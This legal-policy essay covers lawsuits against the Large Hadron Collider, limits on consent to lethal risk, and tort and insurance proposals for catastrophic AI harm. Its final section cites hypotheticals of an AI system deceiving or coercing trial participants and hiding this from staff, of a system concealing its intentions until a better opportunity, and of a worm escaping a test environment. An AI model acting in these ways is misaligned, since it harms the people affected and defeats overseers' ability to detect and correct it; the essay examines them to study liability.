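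In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner, who had no lawyer, sued CERN and several American agencies in Hawaii over the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that the agencies had to comply with the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008), the federal district court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. The United States had contributed $531 million to the project, which cost over $5 billion. The court put this share at less than 10 percent, according to Legal Planet's *Can NEPA save the world?* (2009). By the time of the ruling, the collider had broken down after nine days of operation.

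Wagner appealed and lost. Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010) reports that he lost because he had not shown a "credible threat of harm" and because the American government, which he had sued, did not control the collider. A Swiss lawsuit also failed. Physics World explains that this was because treaties give CERN immunity from legal process in France and Switzerland.

In Germany, a woman asked the Federal Constitutional Court to make the government act against the experiments. The court refused to take up her complaint in February 2010. It held that she had to explain coherently how the collider could cause the alleged disaster, however large, and that general distrust of the laws of physics was not an explanation. Otherwise, the court reasoned, opponents could block any research by warning of a disaster. An administrative court in Cologne rejected another claim in 2011,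 and a higher court dismissed the appeal in 2012.

In January 2010, MIT Technology Review's *The Case of the Collider and the Great Black Hole* correctly said that the suits against the collider had failed on jurisdiction rather than safety. Later that year, the American appeal and the German ruling touched on safety, since both depended partly on whether the threat was credible. But neither court held a trial with expert testimony.

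### When the possible loss is 8 billion lives

If a life is worth $10 million, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. If stopping a project would cost $1 billion, stopping it is worthwhile when the chance that it kills everyone is higher than 1 in 80 million ($1 billion divided by $80 quadrillion).

This is also the result of Posner's formula if the claimant has an even chance of winning. Let q be the probability that going ahead before judgment sets off the disaster, and L the loss. Then Hp is q × L, and the judge should grant the injunction if:

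q > (1 − P)/P × Hd/L

| Claimant's chance of winning (P) | Injunction costs $100 million | Injunction costs $1 billion | Injunction costs $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50 percent** | 1 in 800 million | 1 in 80 million | 1 in 8 million |
| **10 percent** | 1 in 89 million | 1 in 8.9 million | 1 in 890,000 |
| **1 percent** | 1 in 8.1 million | 1 in 810,000 | 1 in 81,000 |

The table gives the chance of disaster at which the injunction breaks even. Even a claimant with a 1 percent chance of winning could stop a $1 billion project if the judge believed there was a 1 in 500,000 chance of human extinction. The delay before a disaster becomes visible does not help the defendant. Otto Rössler, a German scientist who opposed the LHC, calculated that a black hole might take just over five years to destroy the Earth. If so, a collision before the trial could make the judgment useless even if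 the court ruled before the Earth was destroyed.

The break-even points also depend on whose lives the judge counts. If she includes future generations, and they add 99 lives for every person alive today, each probability in the table becomes 100 times smaller. If she treats the loss as infinite, any chance of harm above zero is enough to justify an injunction, provided the claimant has some chance of winning. But the defendant can then reply that his research has a tiny chance of preventing some other extinction, and the formula cannot compare two infinite expected losses.

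The judge has no record of past disasters to help her choose between a risk of 1 in 80 million and one of 1 in 80 billion, and that choice may decide the case. Setting a charge on risk poses the same problem.

### Judging the safety report

The legal scholar Eric Johnson addressed this problem in a 90-page article on the collider. According to Physics World, he argued that jurisdictional obstacles should not prevent justice from being done. He thought that three familiar legal methods failed in such a case: the test for preliminary injunctions, the screening of expert witnesses and cost-benefit analysis. A judge cannot check the physics, and nearly everyone who can belongs to the profession that wants the experiment. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, Johnson (2017) added that people can shield an experiment from challenge by how they frame the question of risk.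 He still argued that courts can and must evaluate such risks, and suggested that they use qualitative reasoning.

The judge can examine the people and the work behind the claim of safety instead of choosing between theories. Johnson asked whether the underlying theory might be defective, whether the scientists might have made mistakes in applying it, whether they had been too credulous or neglected dangers, and whether their interests might have biased them.

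These questions arise in the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider. A 2003 study reassured the public partly because physicists expected any tiny black hole to evaporate. Two physicists then published doubts that real black holes evaporate. In 2007 CERN set up a second group, whose five members all came from its own theory division. They relied on work by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, who found that in some theories with extra dimensions a stable black hole could consume the Earth in as little as 300,000 years.

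Giddings and Mangano therefore looked for evidence in nature. Cosmic rays, which are high-energy particles from space, have struck the Earth throughout its history without destroying it. But a black hole made by a cosmic ray might fly straight through the planet, while one made by two beams colliding head-on might stay. White dwarfs, the dense remains of stars, could stop even the fast-moving black hole. They identified eight suitable white dwarfs that had survived, and concluded that the collider posed no significant risk.

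A judge can follow that history without understanding the equations. It gives some support to both sides, because the original argument had a gap, but physicists found it and offered a better argument. The argument from white dwarfs also avoids a weakness of arguing from the Earth's own survival, since nobody would be here to observe the Earth if it had been destroyed.

The quality of a report matters because a mistake in it may be more likely than the disaster it rules out. Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 1 billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its reasoning is wrong, and if it is wrong the true chance is 1 in 10,000. The overall chance is then about 1 in 10 million, roughly 100 times the report's figure and high enough to justify stopping the $1 billion project. The philosopher Toby Ord and two colleagues made this argument about the Large Hadron Collider.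 It gives a reason to doubt very small probabilities in reports, although the chance that a report is wrong and the risk if it is wrong are themselves guesses.

*Safeguarding the Far Future* (Arvidsson 2023) developed a similar approach into a legal proposal. A reviewer would ask whether a risk assessment is currently as reliable as it should be, considering reasons to doubt the people and organisations that made it and whether they might have relied on flawed information or incomplete knowledge. The reviewer would not estimate the probability of disaster or decide which theory is right, and finding the assessment unreliable would not automatically lead to a ban. An international agency could carry out the review, which matters because national courts often cannot exercise jurisdiction over an organisation like CERN.

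Under Arvidsson's proposal, judges would do what they already do when they assess witnesses. But any research worth doing involves incomplete knowledge, so the result depends on how much reliability the reviewer demands. A badly written report can also reach the right conclusion. The approach is therefore better at showing that somebody should redo an assessment than that a project should never start.

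### Paying to keep an option open

Waiting for a better assessment of a risk can be worth money. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein proposed two precautionary principles to replace the vaguer idea that society should always err on the side of safety. He thought that idea was useless because precautions also carry risks, so it would forbid the precautions too.

Under Sunstein's Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, officials should pay something to keep the option of preventing a permanent loss later when they do not yet know how likely or large it is. Suppose a project would bring $100 million in benefits, but there is a 3 in 1,000 chance that it is dangerous and will cause a permanent loss of $20 billion. The expected loss is $60 million, so starting today has an expected value of $40 million. Suppose also that a year's delay would cost $10 million and allow a study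 to determine whether the project is dangerous. The developers could then cancel it only if it is, so waiting has an expected value of 0.997 × $100 million − $10 million, or $89.7 million.

Waiting is better by almost $50 million, although starting today would also pass a cost-benefit test. But if the study could not resolve any of the uncertainty, the delay would waste $10 million. In the collider dispute, the years between the 2003 study and the white dwarf argument produced useful evidence, but another five years might not have.

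Under the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, officials should take special care against catastrophic worst cases, especially if they cannot assign probabilities to them. Sunstein argued that people tend to underestimate the expected losses from catastrophes, and that politicians put off precautions whose costs come now and whose benefits come much later. The principle can justify spending on precautions even if nobody expects to learn more. How much to spend remains a matter of judgment, and Sunstein wanted officials to consider the costs and dangers of the precautions too.

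Brooks would make option value part of the test for preliminary injunctions. Since the judge will decide again after trial, she should prefer the order whose effects she can more easily reverse later. If both choices are equally reversible, she should follow the legal merits. When a collider might destroy the planet, delaying it by a year is usually the more reversible choice. But a delay can also do irreversible harm if investors leave or the research team breaks up.

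### Claims that could stop anything

If a 1 in 80 million chance of extinction is enough to stop a $1 billion project, a claimant could stop another project, such as a new telescope, by imagining a disaster and asserting that its probability is slightly higher. A court that accepted such claims would give every citizen a veto over research, and a commercial opponent could use it as easily as a frightened neighbour.

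The collider rulings suggest requiring a coherent account of how the activity would cause the harm before considering how large the harm would be. This filter rules out the claim about the telescope, but it is hard to apply at the frontier of physics, where a judge may not be able to tell a speculative mechanism from an incoherent one. Johnson's and Arvidsson's questions could then serve as a second filter, since a claimant who can point to a gap in a published safety argument has done more than assert a number.

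A judge can also ask, as Giddings and Mangano did, whether similar events already happen in nature without causing the feared harm, and whether stopping the project would create comparable dangers. Even if the claimant satisfies the judge on all these points, the order can be narrow. The judge could delay the project for six months while independent scientists review a particular argument, much as the Eighth Circuit gave Reserve time to change its methods instead of closing the plant.

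American federal courts also normally require the claimant to post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the injunction turns out to be wrong. The bond discourages frivolous claims, but it also stops people who have good evidence and too little money. Two private citizens, for example, could not post $100 million to delay a collider even if they were right. For this reason, judges in environmental cases often set a token amount, which leaves the defendant to bear most of the cost of a mistaken injunction.

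## Limits on consent to lethal and catastrophic risk

The law sometimes forbids a dangerous activity even when everyone in danger has agreed to it. If two men agree to a duel and one kills the other, the dead man's consent is no defence. This is an inalienability rule because it prevents people from giving up their protection against death or injury at any price.

### Reasons to refuse consent

The simplest reason to make an entitlement inalienable is harm to third parties. Calabresi and Melamed imagined that Taney wants to sell his land to Chase, who would pollute the neighbourhood. The neighbours could pay Taney not to sell, but free-riding would probably prevent this. The state could instead tax the sale according to the harm. But if Chase would gain at most $1 million and the neighbours would lose between $5 million and $20 million, nobody would pay the tax, so the state may as well ban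 the sale and avoid calculating the harm.

Officials cannot put an objective price on some costs to third parties. For example, if Taney sells a kidney or sells himself into slavery, Marshall may be unhappy to see it. Calabresi and Melamed called such costs "moralisms" and thought the state must either ignore them or forbid the sale. But if strangers' distress were reason enough to stop people risking their own lives, it would also justify banning mountaineering, since deaths on mountains upset strangers too.

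People may want rules that bind themselves. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not give in to the Sirens, and citizens may pass a bill of rights to protect themselves from their own momentary temptations. Calabresi and Melamed called this self-paternalism, because it respects each person's judgment about what is best for her in the long run. True paternalism overrides that judgment on the assumption that other people sometimes know better than someone does what will make him better off, as when the law restricts what children may do.

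The last reason Calabresi and Melamed gave for inalienability was distribution, and they warned that this motive may lie behind a ban that its supporters defend on other grounds. A ban on selling babies, for example, makes people who could have sold them poorer and benefits those who can get an unwanted baby for nothing.

One offer can raise all of these concerns. Suppose an employer offers $50,000 to a worker in debt for a job with a 1 in 20 chance of killing him. His children might lose a parent, and strangers might find the bargain repugnant. He might have voted to ban such jobs before he fell into debt. Officials may think he underestimates the danger, or hope that a ban will make employers pay to make the work safer. Each argument for a ban depends on different facts. If he has no dependants, the harm to third parties largely disappears, and if he understands the odds perfectly, officials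 can't argue that he underestimates the danger.

### Restrictions short of a ban

In her 1985 article *Inalienability and the Theory of Property Rights*, the legal scholar Susan Rose-Ackerman distinguished restrictions on selling something from restrictions on giving it away.

| | Gifts allowed | Gifts forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Sales allowed** | Most possessions | The assets of an insolvent debtor, who may sell them at a fair price but not give them to friends |
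| **Sales forbidden** | A kidney, in many countries | A vote |

Rose-Ackerman also considered rules about who may hold property and what the holder must do with it. American homesteading laws, for example, gave land to settlers who lived on it and farmed it. As Fennell (2009) explains in *Adjusting Alienability*, Rose-Ackerman saw that restrictions can sort people. If a condition burdens speculators more than farmers, the speculators will stay away, and officials don't have to tell the two apart.

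Fennell applied this idea to hold-outs. The usual remedy is to make a transfer easier by replacing the owner's veto with damages, but making the transfer harder can also work. The court in *Boomer* feared that neighbours would use an injunction to extract money. If it had let each neighbour choose between damages and an injunction that he could never sell, anyone who only wanted money would have taken the damages. But a neighbour who sincerely wanted clean air could have closed a $45 million plant over a $12,500 loss, and the company could not have bought him out. Ian Ayres and Kristin Madison, whose work Fennell cites, examined injunctions that cannot be sold.

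Restrictions on sale can also replace controls on use. Fennell cites Richard Epstein's examples of guns, alcohol and drugs. Controlling who buys explosives is easier than watching what every buyer does with them.

In *Limited Inalienability Rules*, Porat and Sugarman (2019) proposed a compromise in which a person may transfer an entitlement but always keeps the right to revoke the transfer without penalty. The right to revoke is useful when the danger is spread over time. If a volunteer faces a 1 in 1,000 risk from each of ten weekly injections and leaves after two, she avoids four-fifths of the total risk. But if all the risk comes from a single injection, revoking her consent afterwards does not reduce it.

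### What is wrong with putting a price on a body

Many people would let a woman give her sister a kidney but not sell one to a stranger. Radin (1987), in *Market-Inalienability*, defended such rules by distinguishing property that money can replace from property bound up with a person's identity. She thought bodily integrity was too personal to count as property at all, because it is part of a person rather than an object the person owns.

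Radin objected to thinking about people in market terms, as well as to a kind of sale. Richard Posner, for example, had analysed rape in terms of a market for marriage and sex. One objection is that people who use cost-benefit analysis may underestimate what victims suffer. Radin also objected to analyses that reach the right answer, because weighing the victim's costs against the rapist's benefits assumes that rape benefits him. She argued that talking about people this way gradually changes how they understand themselves and each other.

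Radin's argument also challenges a charge on risk that values each life at $10 million. The usual reply is that officials must decide how much to spend on road barriers whether or not they name a figure, and that naming one helps them treat similar dangers alike. Officials who use a figure this way are not buying anyone's life. Radin's objection is stronger against a rich man who, for his own amusement, wants to pay a poor man to risk death.

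She did not conclude that the law should ban every such sale. In an unequal world, a ban may take away poor people's best offer and give them nothing in return, so it may be better to allow a restricted market. Her later essay *From Babyselling to Boilerplate* discusses the related view that "desperate exchanges" are wrongful. If desperation is the problem, paying off the worker's debts would remove it, whereas banning the dangerous job would leave him in debt.

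### Waiving a right, selling it and losing it

In *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, Feinberg (1977) argued that an inalienable right to life does not rule out every choice to die. He argued that it can seem to because people confuse several things that can happen to a right.

A person forfeits a right when she loses it through her own misconduct, as a negligent motorist may lose her licence. She waives a right when she releases someone from a duty but keeps the right. A landowner who invites a stranger in has waived her right to keep him out, but she can still ask him to leave. She relinquishes a right when she gives it up for good. Feinberg's example is a man who becomes another's slave in return for $1 million, paid in advance to a cause he supports. A landowner can charge for a single visit or sell the land, so payment alone does not show whether she has waived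 a right or relinquished it.

Feinberg applied the same distinctions to life. In one of his examples, a man signs a contract that lets somebody kill him at any time. He has relinquished his right to life even if he dies of old age, because he can never take his consent back. In another, the young men of a village hunt and kill one another in a forest for an hour during a spring festival. Each player gives up his protection for that hour and recovers it if he survives. A patient who asks a doctor to end her life has only waived her right, because she can change her mind until the last moment.

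Whether she may waive it depends on what kind of right it is. Some rights are mandatory, which means that the holder must exercise them. A child has a right to go to school but may not refuse. Other rights are discretionary, such as the right to travel, which includes the right to stay at home. Feinberg described three views of the right to life:

- On the paternalist view, the right is mandatory. Life always benefits the person who has it, so she has a duty to go on living.
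- On the view he attributed to the American founders, the right is discretionary but inalienable. She may choose to die, but she may not give anyone else permanent control over that choice.
- On the extreme antipaternalist view, she may even relinquish the right itself if she does so voluntarily. The state could still refuse to enforce the contract, because it may never have good enough evidence that her choice was voluntary.

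Feinberg favoured reading the founders in the second way, which makes an inalienable right compatible with voluntary euthanasia. His historical claim is open to dispute. Samuel Adams wrote that people could not give away their natural rights because those rights were gifts from God, which could equally support a duty to stay alive. Wolfe (2018) argues that the most plausible argument from the Declaration of Independence opposes euthanasia, and that the word "unalienable" is decisive. But Feinberg's distinction does not depend on what Jefferson meant, because a law can refuse to enforce the contract to kill and still let a patient ask for death.

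### From duels to medical experiments

Courts have mostly asked whether an activity harms the public, and have rarely used Feinberg's distinctions. As the House of Lords recounted in *Regina v Brown* (1993), English law at first allowed duels between willing opponents and later tolerated them. Even then, a man could not consent to an injury that deprived him of a limb he needed for fighting, because the king would lose a soldier. After duelling became unlawful, judges insisted on convictions, but juries were reluctant.

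In 1882 an English court held that fighters could not consent to a public prize-fight. Mr Justice Stephen thought that the public had an interest in the fighters' lives and health, and that such fights were disorderly. He contrasted them with wrestling, football and sparring with gloves, which did not normally put life and limb in serious danger. Feinberg gave similar reasons for banning his spring festival. The festival would kill many young people and leave widows and orphans, and public opinion might shame men into taking part. The same pressure made it doubtful that duellists really chose to fight.

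Neither reason fits *Brown* easily. A group of men had hurt one another in private during sado-masochistic sex, and none of the victims suffered a permanent injury. The House of Lords upheld convictions for assault and wounding despite the victims' consent. Lord Templeman accepted that people may consent to injuries in lawful activities such as surgery, tattooing and boxing. He refused to extend this to sado-masochism because he thought it glorified cruelty, carried unpredictable dangers and could spread infection. He also pointed out that some victims were very young and that the men had used drink and drugs to obtain consent.

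According to The Student Lawyer's *R v Brown 20 Years On*, critics of *Brown* suspect that the judges disapproved of homosexuality more than violence, and cite the later case of *Wilson*, which involved a heterosexual couple. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, noted that the law allowed people to whip one another for religious reasons but not for sexual pleasure. Ayesha (2026) objects on technical grounds that the assault offence depends on an underlying unlawful act, which consent can normally make lawful. Lord Templeman's remarks about youth and drugs are good reasons to ask whether each victim truly consented, but they don't explain why a sober adult's consent should be disregarded.

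The California Supreme Court considered another kind of consent in *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963). When Hugo Tunkl entered a charitable research hospital in 1956, he signed a form that released it from liability for its employees' wrongful acts. He later sued over the alleged negligence of two doctors. The court held that the release was invalid because agreements between hospitals and patients affect the public interest. According to the Global Health and Human Rights Database's summary of the case, the form was also a contract of adhesion, which the weaker party must accept as written or reject entirely.

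Tunkl could still consent to a risky operation, but he could not give up in advance his claim to damages if the doctors were careless. A liability rule therefore protected his entitlement, and he could not sell it. Suppose a hospital treats 10,000 patients, and negligence injures ten of them at a cost of $200,000 each. If the hospital passes the $2 million on, each patient pays $200 more, and the ten injured patients receive $200,000 each. Calabresi and Melamed used this sort of rule to illustrate redistribution from customers a product does not harm to those it does. The rule also gives the hospital a reason to prevent the injuries.

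American courts now enforce many such releases. According to *Assumption of Risk in Consumer Contracts and the Distraction of Unconscionability*, a customer usually has to show that the contract was extremely unfair to escape one. California still limits them. The law firm Horvitz & Levy describes a case in which a cyclist signed a release before a ride, then hit a pothole in Oakland and suffered a brain injury. The state's supreme court held that the release could not excuse the city from a statutory duty meant to protect public safety.

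Assisted dying is the extreme case of consent to harm, since death is the aim. The philosopher Frances Kamm distinguishes euthanasia, in which someone else performs the final act, from physician-assisted suicide, in which the patient does. In the cases she considers, the death is for the patient's good. Places that allow either practice, such as the Netherlands and Oregon, impose conditions meant to establish that the patient's request is genuine.

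In human challenge trials, researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers to study a disease or test a vaccine. In 2021 researchers in London exposed 36 young adults to the virus that causes Covid-19. About half became infected, and none became seriously ill. These trials mostly benefit people other than the volunteers, so researchers choose volunteers who are unlikely to die. *The Nuremberg Code*, which American judges set out in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors, limits the risk of any experiment according to its humanitarian importance. It also forbids experiments that researchers have reason to expect will cause death or disabling injury, "except, perhaps," those in which the doctors are also subjects. A doctor who joins the experiment gives evidence that he thinks it worthwhile, but he does not make it safer for the other volunteers.

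| Activity | Who bears the risk | Danger of death | Purpose | Does consent make it lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Duel** | Duellists and their dependants | High | Honour | No |
| **Bare-knuckle prize-fight** | Fighters, and bystanders if there is disorder | Serious | Money and entertainment | No |
| **Boxing** | Boxers | Lower | Sport | Yes |
| **Sado-masochism in *Brown*** | Participants | Hard to predict | Sexual pleasure | No |
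| **Hospital treatment with a release** | Patient | Varies | The patient's health | Yes for the treatment, no for the release |
| **Assisted dying** | Patient | Certain | Relief for the patient | In some places |
| **Challenge trial** | Volunteers, and their contacts if infection spreads | Very low | Medical knowledge | Yes, subject to review |
| **Experiment expected to kill** | Volunteers | High | Medical knowledge | No, with a possible exception |

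The probability of death does not explain these results by itself, since some places allow assisted dying, while the men in *Brown* were punished although they had caused no permanent injury. The probability of death matters more when someone else benefits. A patient may accept a very dangerous operation for her own sake, but researchers may not expose a volunteer to the same danger for the sake of science. This may seem inconsistent, because a dying patient might prefer a death that helped others, but the rule can plausibly be defended as protection against researchers who stand to gain from her death and so have a reason to persuade her. That defence leaves open whether she has the right to give up her life.

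*Brown* fits this pattern least well. An English court said in 1981 that people should not injure each other "for no good reason", which leaves judges to decide which reasons are good. Judges have accepted boxing but not the sado-masochism in *Brown*, although boxers also try to hurt their opponents.

### When the danger falls on everyone

All of these cases involve people who can speak for themselves. A project that might kill everyone is different because, on Feinberg's account, a person who waives a right releases others only from a duty they owe to her, not from one they owe to her neighbour. If all but one of 8 billion people agreed to the project, the last person's right would remain unchanged. Unanimity is unlikely even among 10,000 people, and many of the people the project would endanger cannot consent.

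About 2 billion people are under 15. Parents can consent for their children to some extent, and Lord Templeman included ritual circumcision among the activities that are lawful with consent by or on behalf of the person who undergoes them. But parents normally have this power so that they can look after their child, which is why they may approve a dangerous heart operation that the child needs but may not enter the child in a duel.

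Future people have nobody with even that authority. A government could appoint an advocate to argue for them, but that appointment alone would not give the advocate the power to waive their rights. If a company buries poison that will leak in 200 years, the people it injures will have rights when the poison reaches them, even though none of them exists today.

Extinction is harder to describe in these terms, because people who never exist have no rights to infringe. The philosopher Derek Parfit raised a related difficulty in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Large policies affect which people meet and therefore who is born, so someone harmed by an old policy may not have existed without it. Arguing against extinction on behalf of the unborn may therefore require an appeal to the value of the lives that would be lost. The rights of everyone now alive still count against the project in the ordinary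 way.

A majority vote does not supply the missing consent either. If 60 percent of 8 billion people voted for the project, 3.2 billion would have refused. Feinberg distinguishes an inalienable right, which its holder cannot give away, from an "indefeasible" right, which others cannot take from her without her consent. A majority that outvotes her is taking or limiting her right. That may sometimes be legitimate, but it needs a justification other than her consent.

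### Substitutes for consent

One possible justification for imposing a risk without consent is that people would have agreed if asked. Doctors rely on this reasoning when they operate on an unconscious patient. They can't ask her, waiting may kill her, and nearly everyone in her position would want the operation. The same reasoning doesn't justify operating on a patient who is awake and refuses. If a project endangers everyone, hypothetical consent could more easily justify exposing an infant to the risk than exposing an adult who has refused.

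It also matters whose agreement one imagines. Suppose a project has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, but would otherwise produce a cure that reduces each living person's risk of early death by 1 in 1,000. A person who thought only of her own survival would accept, since the cure reduces her risk of death by ten times as much as the project adds. The cure would save about 8 million of the 8 billion people alive, while the expected number of deaths from the project is 800,000. If extinction would also prevent 99 future lives for every person alive, the expected loss rises to 80 million lives, ten times the number of living people the cure would save.

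Future people might benefit from the cure too. If it saved 1 in 1,000 of them, it would save about 800 million lives altogether, and the project would again look worthwhile. But if safer research would find the same cure in 20 years, most of those people would have it anyway. Only people who would otherwise die in the meantime would gain from taking the risk now. So the result depends on what would happen without the project, and its supporters may find it hard to judge that impartially.

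A different defence appeals to democratic authority. People disagree about nuclear power and speed limits, and a state that waited for everyone's consent could do nothing about either. A fair vote gives each adult an equal say, and those who lose may have a duty to accept the result. This argument is strong for ordinary risks within one country, but weaker when most of the people in danger have no vote. If a country of 80 million approved a project that endangered the whole world, and 60 percent of its inhabitants supported it, those supporters would be 0.6 percent of the people at risk.

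Elections also let the losers try again. Voters who regret a speed limit can change it, but nobody can reverse a decision that has killed everyone. A constitution could therefore forbid a government to take such risks, just as a bill of rights keeps a majority from giving way to temptation. Refusing a risky project can also do irreversible harm, since people may die waiting for a cure it would have provided. But the survivors can still approve the project later.

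The third substitute is benefit to the people exposed. On McCarthy's account, a project's benefits can justify the risk it imposes if whoever runs it will compensate anyone it harms. But if the project kills everyone, nobody is left to compensate, so the benefit would have to reach people before the disaster or justify the risk without compensation.

The Nuremberg Code's conditions suggest how to test a claim of benefit. An experiment must promise results for the good of society that researchers cannot get by other means, and its importance must justify the risk. Work on a vaccine against a pandemic that is killing millions could meet these conditions, but work on a faster way to make a cosmetic would not. The Code also requires the volunteer's consent, so the benefits of a dangerous project would not be enough to meet its standard even if the project put only one laboratory volunteer at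 risk.

### The consenter's own good and other people's rights

A challenge trial can fall under either kind of restriction, depending on the disease. Suppose a volunteer agrees to an infection that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing her. If the infection cannot spread, a rule that stops her is mainly for her own good. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that she starts an outbreak that kills 10,000 people, the expected number of deaths among others is 10, or 100,000 times her own risk. Her consent covers nearly everyone in danger in the first case, but it does not cover the people an outbreak could kill in the second.

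If a restriction exists for a research volunteer's own good, evidence that she understands the danger and chose it freely weakens the case for it. A waiting period or a right to withdraw may be enough to protect her. A rule that protects other people should not be relaxed because of such evidence. It can be relaxed if researchers isolate her until she is no longer infectious, because the danger is then limited to the person who accepted it.

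A ban on projects that endanger everyone therefore need not be paternalistic or treat the right to life as mandatory, meaning that its holder may not waive it. The ban can leave each person free to risk her own life and still stop a project because some of the people it endangers have refused consent and others can neither give nor refuse it.

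## Damages and insurance for catastrophic AI harm

Some researchers fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping terrorists build a biological weapon or by pursuing goals its developers did not intend. A liability rule fails if the disaster costs far more than the developer owns or leaves nobody able to sue, so several proposals try to make developers pay earlier.

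### Punitive damages for near misses

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes using smaller accidents to charge for the risk of larger ones. American courts can award punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, against people who act with malice or recklessness. Weil would have courts also award them when an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe.

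In Weil's example, a company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from the staff. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. Weil would divide that $2 billion among the participants, awarding each $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

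These figures give the company the right incentive only if the smaller accident was certain to happen. If the accident had a 10 percent chance of happening, the company would have expected to pay $200 million for a risk that cost society $2 billion. To correct for this, the court has to divide the expected cost of the catastrophe by the probability of the accident. Suppose that releasing a system creates a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 quadrillion loss, which is an expected cost of $10 billion. If a related accident has a 10 percent chance of happening first, the award must be $100 billion. If the loss were instead $80 quadrillion, the value of 8 billion lives, the award would be $800 billion.

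Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each plaintiff's share, S:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

N is the expected cost of catastrophes for which nobody could collect damages. CP is the plaintiff's loss, and CT is all the compensable harm that the developer should have expected to cause. EP measures how much precautions against the kind of injury the plaintiff suffered also reduce the catastrophic risk. If halving the expected injury halves the risk, EP is 1, but if it reduces the risk by only 10 percent, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of this measure across all compensable harms.

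Suppose N is $10 billion and the system could have two kinds of accident, each with a 10 percent chance of doing $100 million of harm. CT is then $20 million. One accident would involve deception and have an EP of 1, and the other would be an ordinary programming error with an EP of 0.2. The average EP is 0.6, so the award is about $83 billion for the deception and $17 billion for the error. The developer expects to pay $10 billion in total, but has much more reason to prevent the deception than the error.

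Weil suggested that juries could estimate CT from the harm the system actually did, since the developer would probably withdraw it after the first failure. That estimate would ignore the chance that no accident would have happened, which is the same mistake as in the clinical trial example.

Estimating N is harder. Weil would have experts test how likely it is that a system could cause a particular catastrophe, and how likely it would be to do so if it could. If each probability is one in 1,000, the risk is one in a million. The jury would then ask what a reasonable developer would have estimated before releasing the system. Weil argued that every policy for reducing AI risk relies on such an estimate, and that a jury knows more than a regulator because it has seen a particular system fail. But a cheap safety rule may be worthwhile whether the risk is one in a million or one in 100 million,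 whereas damages should be 100 times higher in the first case.

The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a fixed formula that would raise punitive damages according to how many warning signs on a checklist were present. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview, Weil said Hanson wanted to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil found the formula arbitrary, partly because many of the signs are matters of degree.

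American law is also an obstacle. Courts would have to drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, or a legislature could remove it. But the Supreme Court has held that the Constitution limits punitive damages, and said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the victim's loss would be valid. The punitive damages in the clinical trial are 200 times the loss.

### Who could pay, and what if no accident comes first

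Weil told AXRP that, as he understood it, the largest insurance policies cover about $10 billion. At $10 million a life, that would cover 1,000 deaths. A developer who could pay no more than $10 billion would expect to lose only $1 billion from a 10 percent chance of a $100 billion award. Punitive damages were meant to get around the judgment-proof problem, but the problem returns when the award exceeds what the developer can pay.

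The problem is worse if the smaller accident is unlikely. The table is for a catastrophic risk with an expected cost of $10 billion and a developer that can pay up to $100 billion.

| Chance of a related accident | Award needed | What the developer expects to pay |
|---|---|---|
| **50 percent** | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| **10 percent** | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| **1 percent** | $1 trillion | $1 billion |
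| **0.1 percent** | $10 trillion | $100 million |
| **None** | No award is possible | $0 |

If the developer reduces the chance of a small accident from 10 percent to 1 percent, its expected punitive damages fall by $9 billion, even if the chance of a catastrophe stays the same. It could therefore profit from preventing small accidents from which people would have learned about the risk of a catastrophe.

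Weil acknowledged that his proposal works badly if developers and their insurers are confident that no compensable accident will precede a catastrophe. He saw no strong reason to expect this, but he noted that the AI system in his clinical trial example could have done far more harm if it had hidden its intentions until it had a better opportunity. If a system did that, courts would have no earlier accident for which to punish its developer.

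### Whether tort law should lead or fill gaps

Weil was replying to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung's *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024). They thought that tort law, under which people sue for injuries and other civil wrongs, should fill the gap until legislatures regulate the most capable AI systems, and then support that regulation. In one of their examples, researchers ask an AI model to write a computer worm, which escapes from the test environment and damages millions of machines. Under existing law, the developer may be liable if it was negligent.

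They gave several reasons for not relying on such claims. Someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that the thief used AI. Courts develop new rules slowly, because most claims settle and the rest can take years. They also raised the judgment-proof problem, which is that a defendant may not have enough money to pay the damages it owes.

Another concern was that liability lets the most optimistic company decide whether a system is safe, which resembles the winner's curse. Suppose five developers could each earn $5 billion by releasing similar systems, and each release would do $10 billion of expected harm. They estimate the harm at $2 billion, $6 billion, $10 billion, $14 billion and $18 billion. Their average estimate is correct, but the developer with the lowest estimate releases its system.

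Weil answered that a legislature could settle the liability rules in advance and require insurance. The optimistic developer would then have to persuade a more cautious insurer to cover it. This helps only if the insurers themselves avoid the winner's curse, since a developer will prefer whichever insurer thinks the risk is smallest.

His main argument was that nobody knows how to make AI systems safe at every level of capability, so a regulator cannot just write down the necessary precautions. Strict liability leaves that problem to developers, who know most about their systems, and gives them a reason to look for methods that no rule requires. On Shavell's criteria, developers' greater knowledge favours liability, but their inability to pay for a catastrophe favours regulation.

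In September 2024, Ramakrishnan wrote that detailed rules might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. By 2026, he thought they were emerging, and he called more urgently for regulation in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He wanted independent experts or officials to have the legal power to check whether developers were investigating and reducing the risks.

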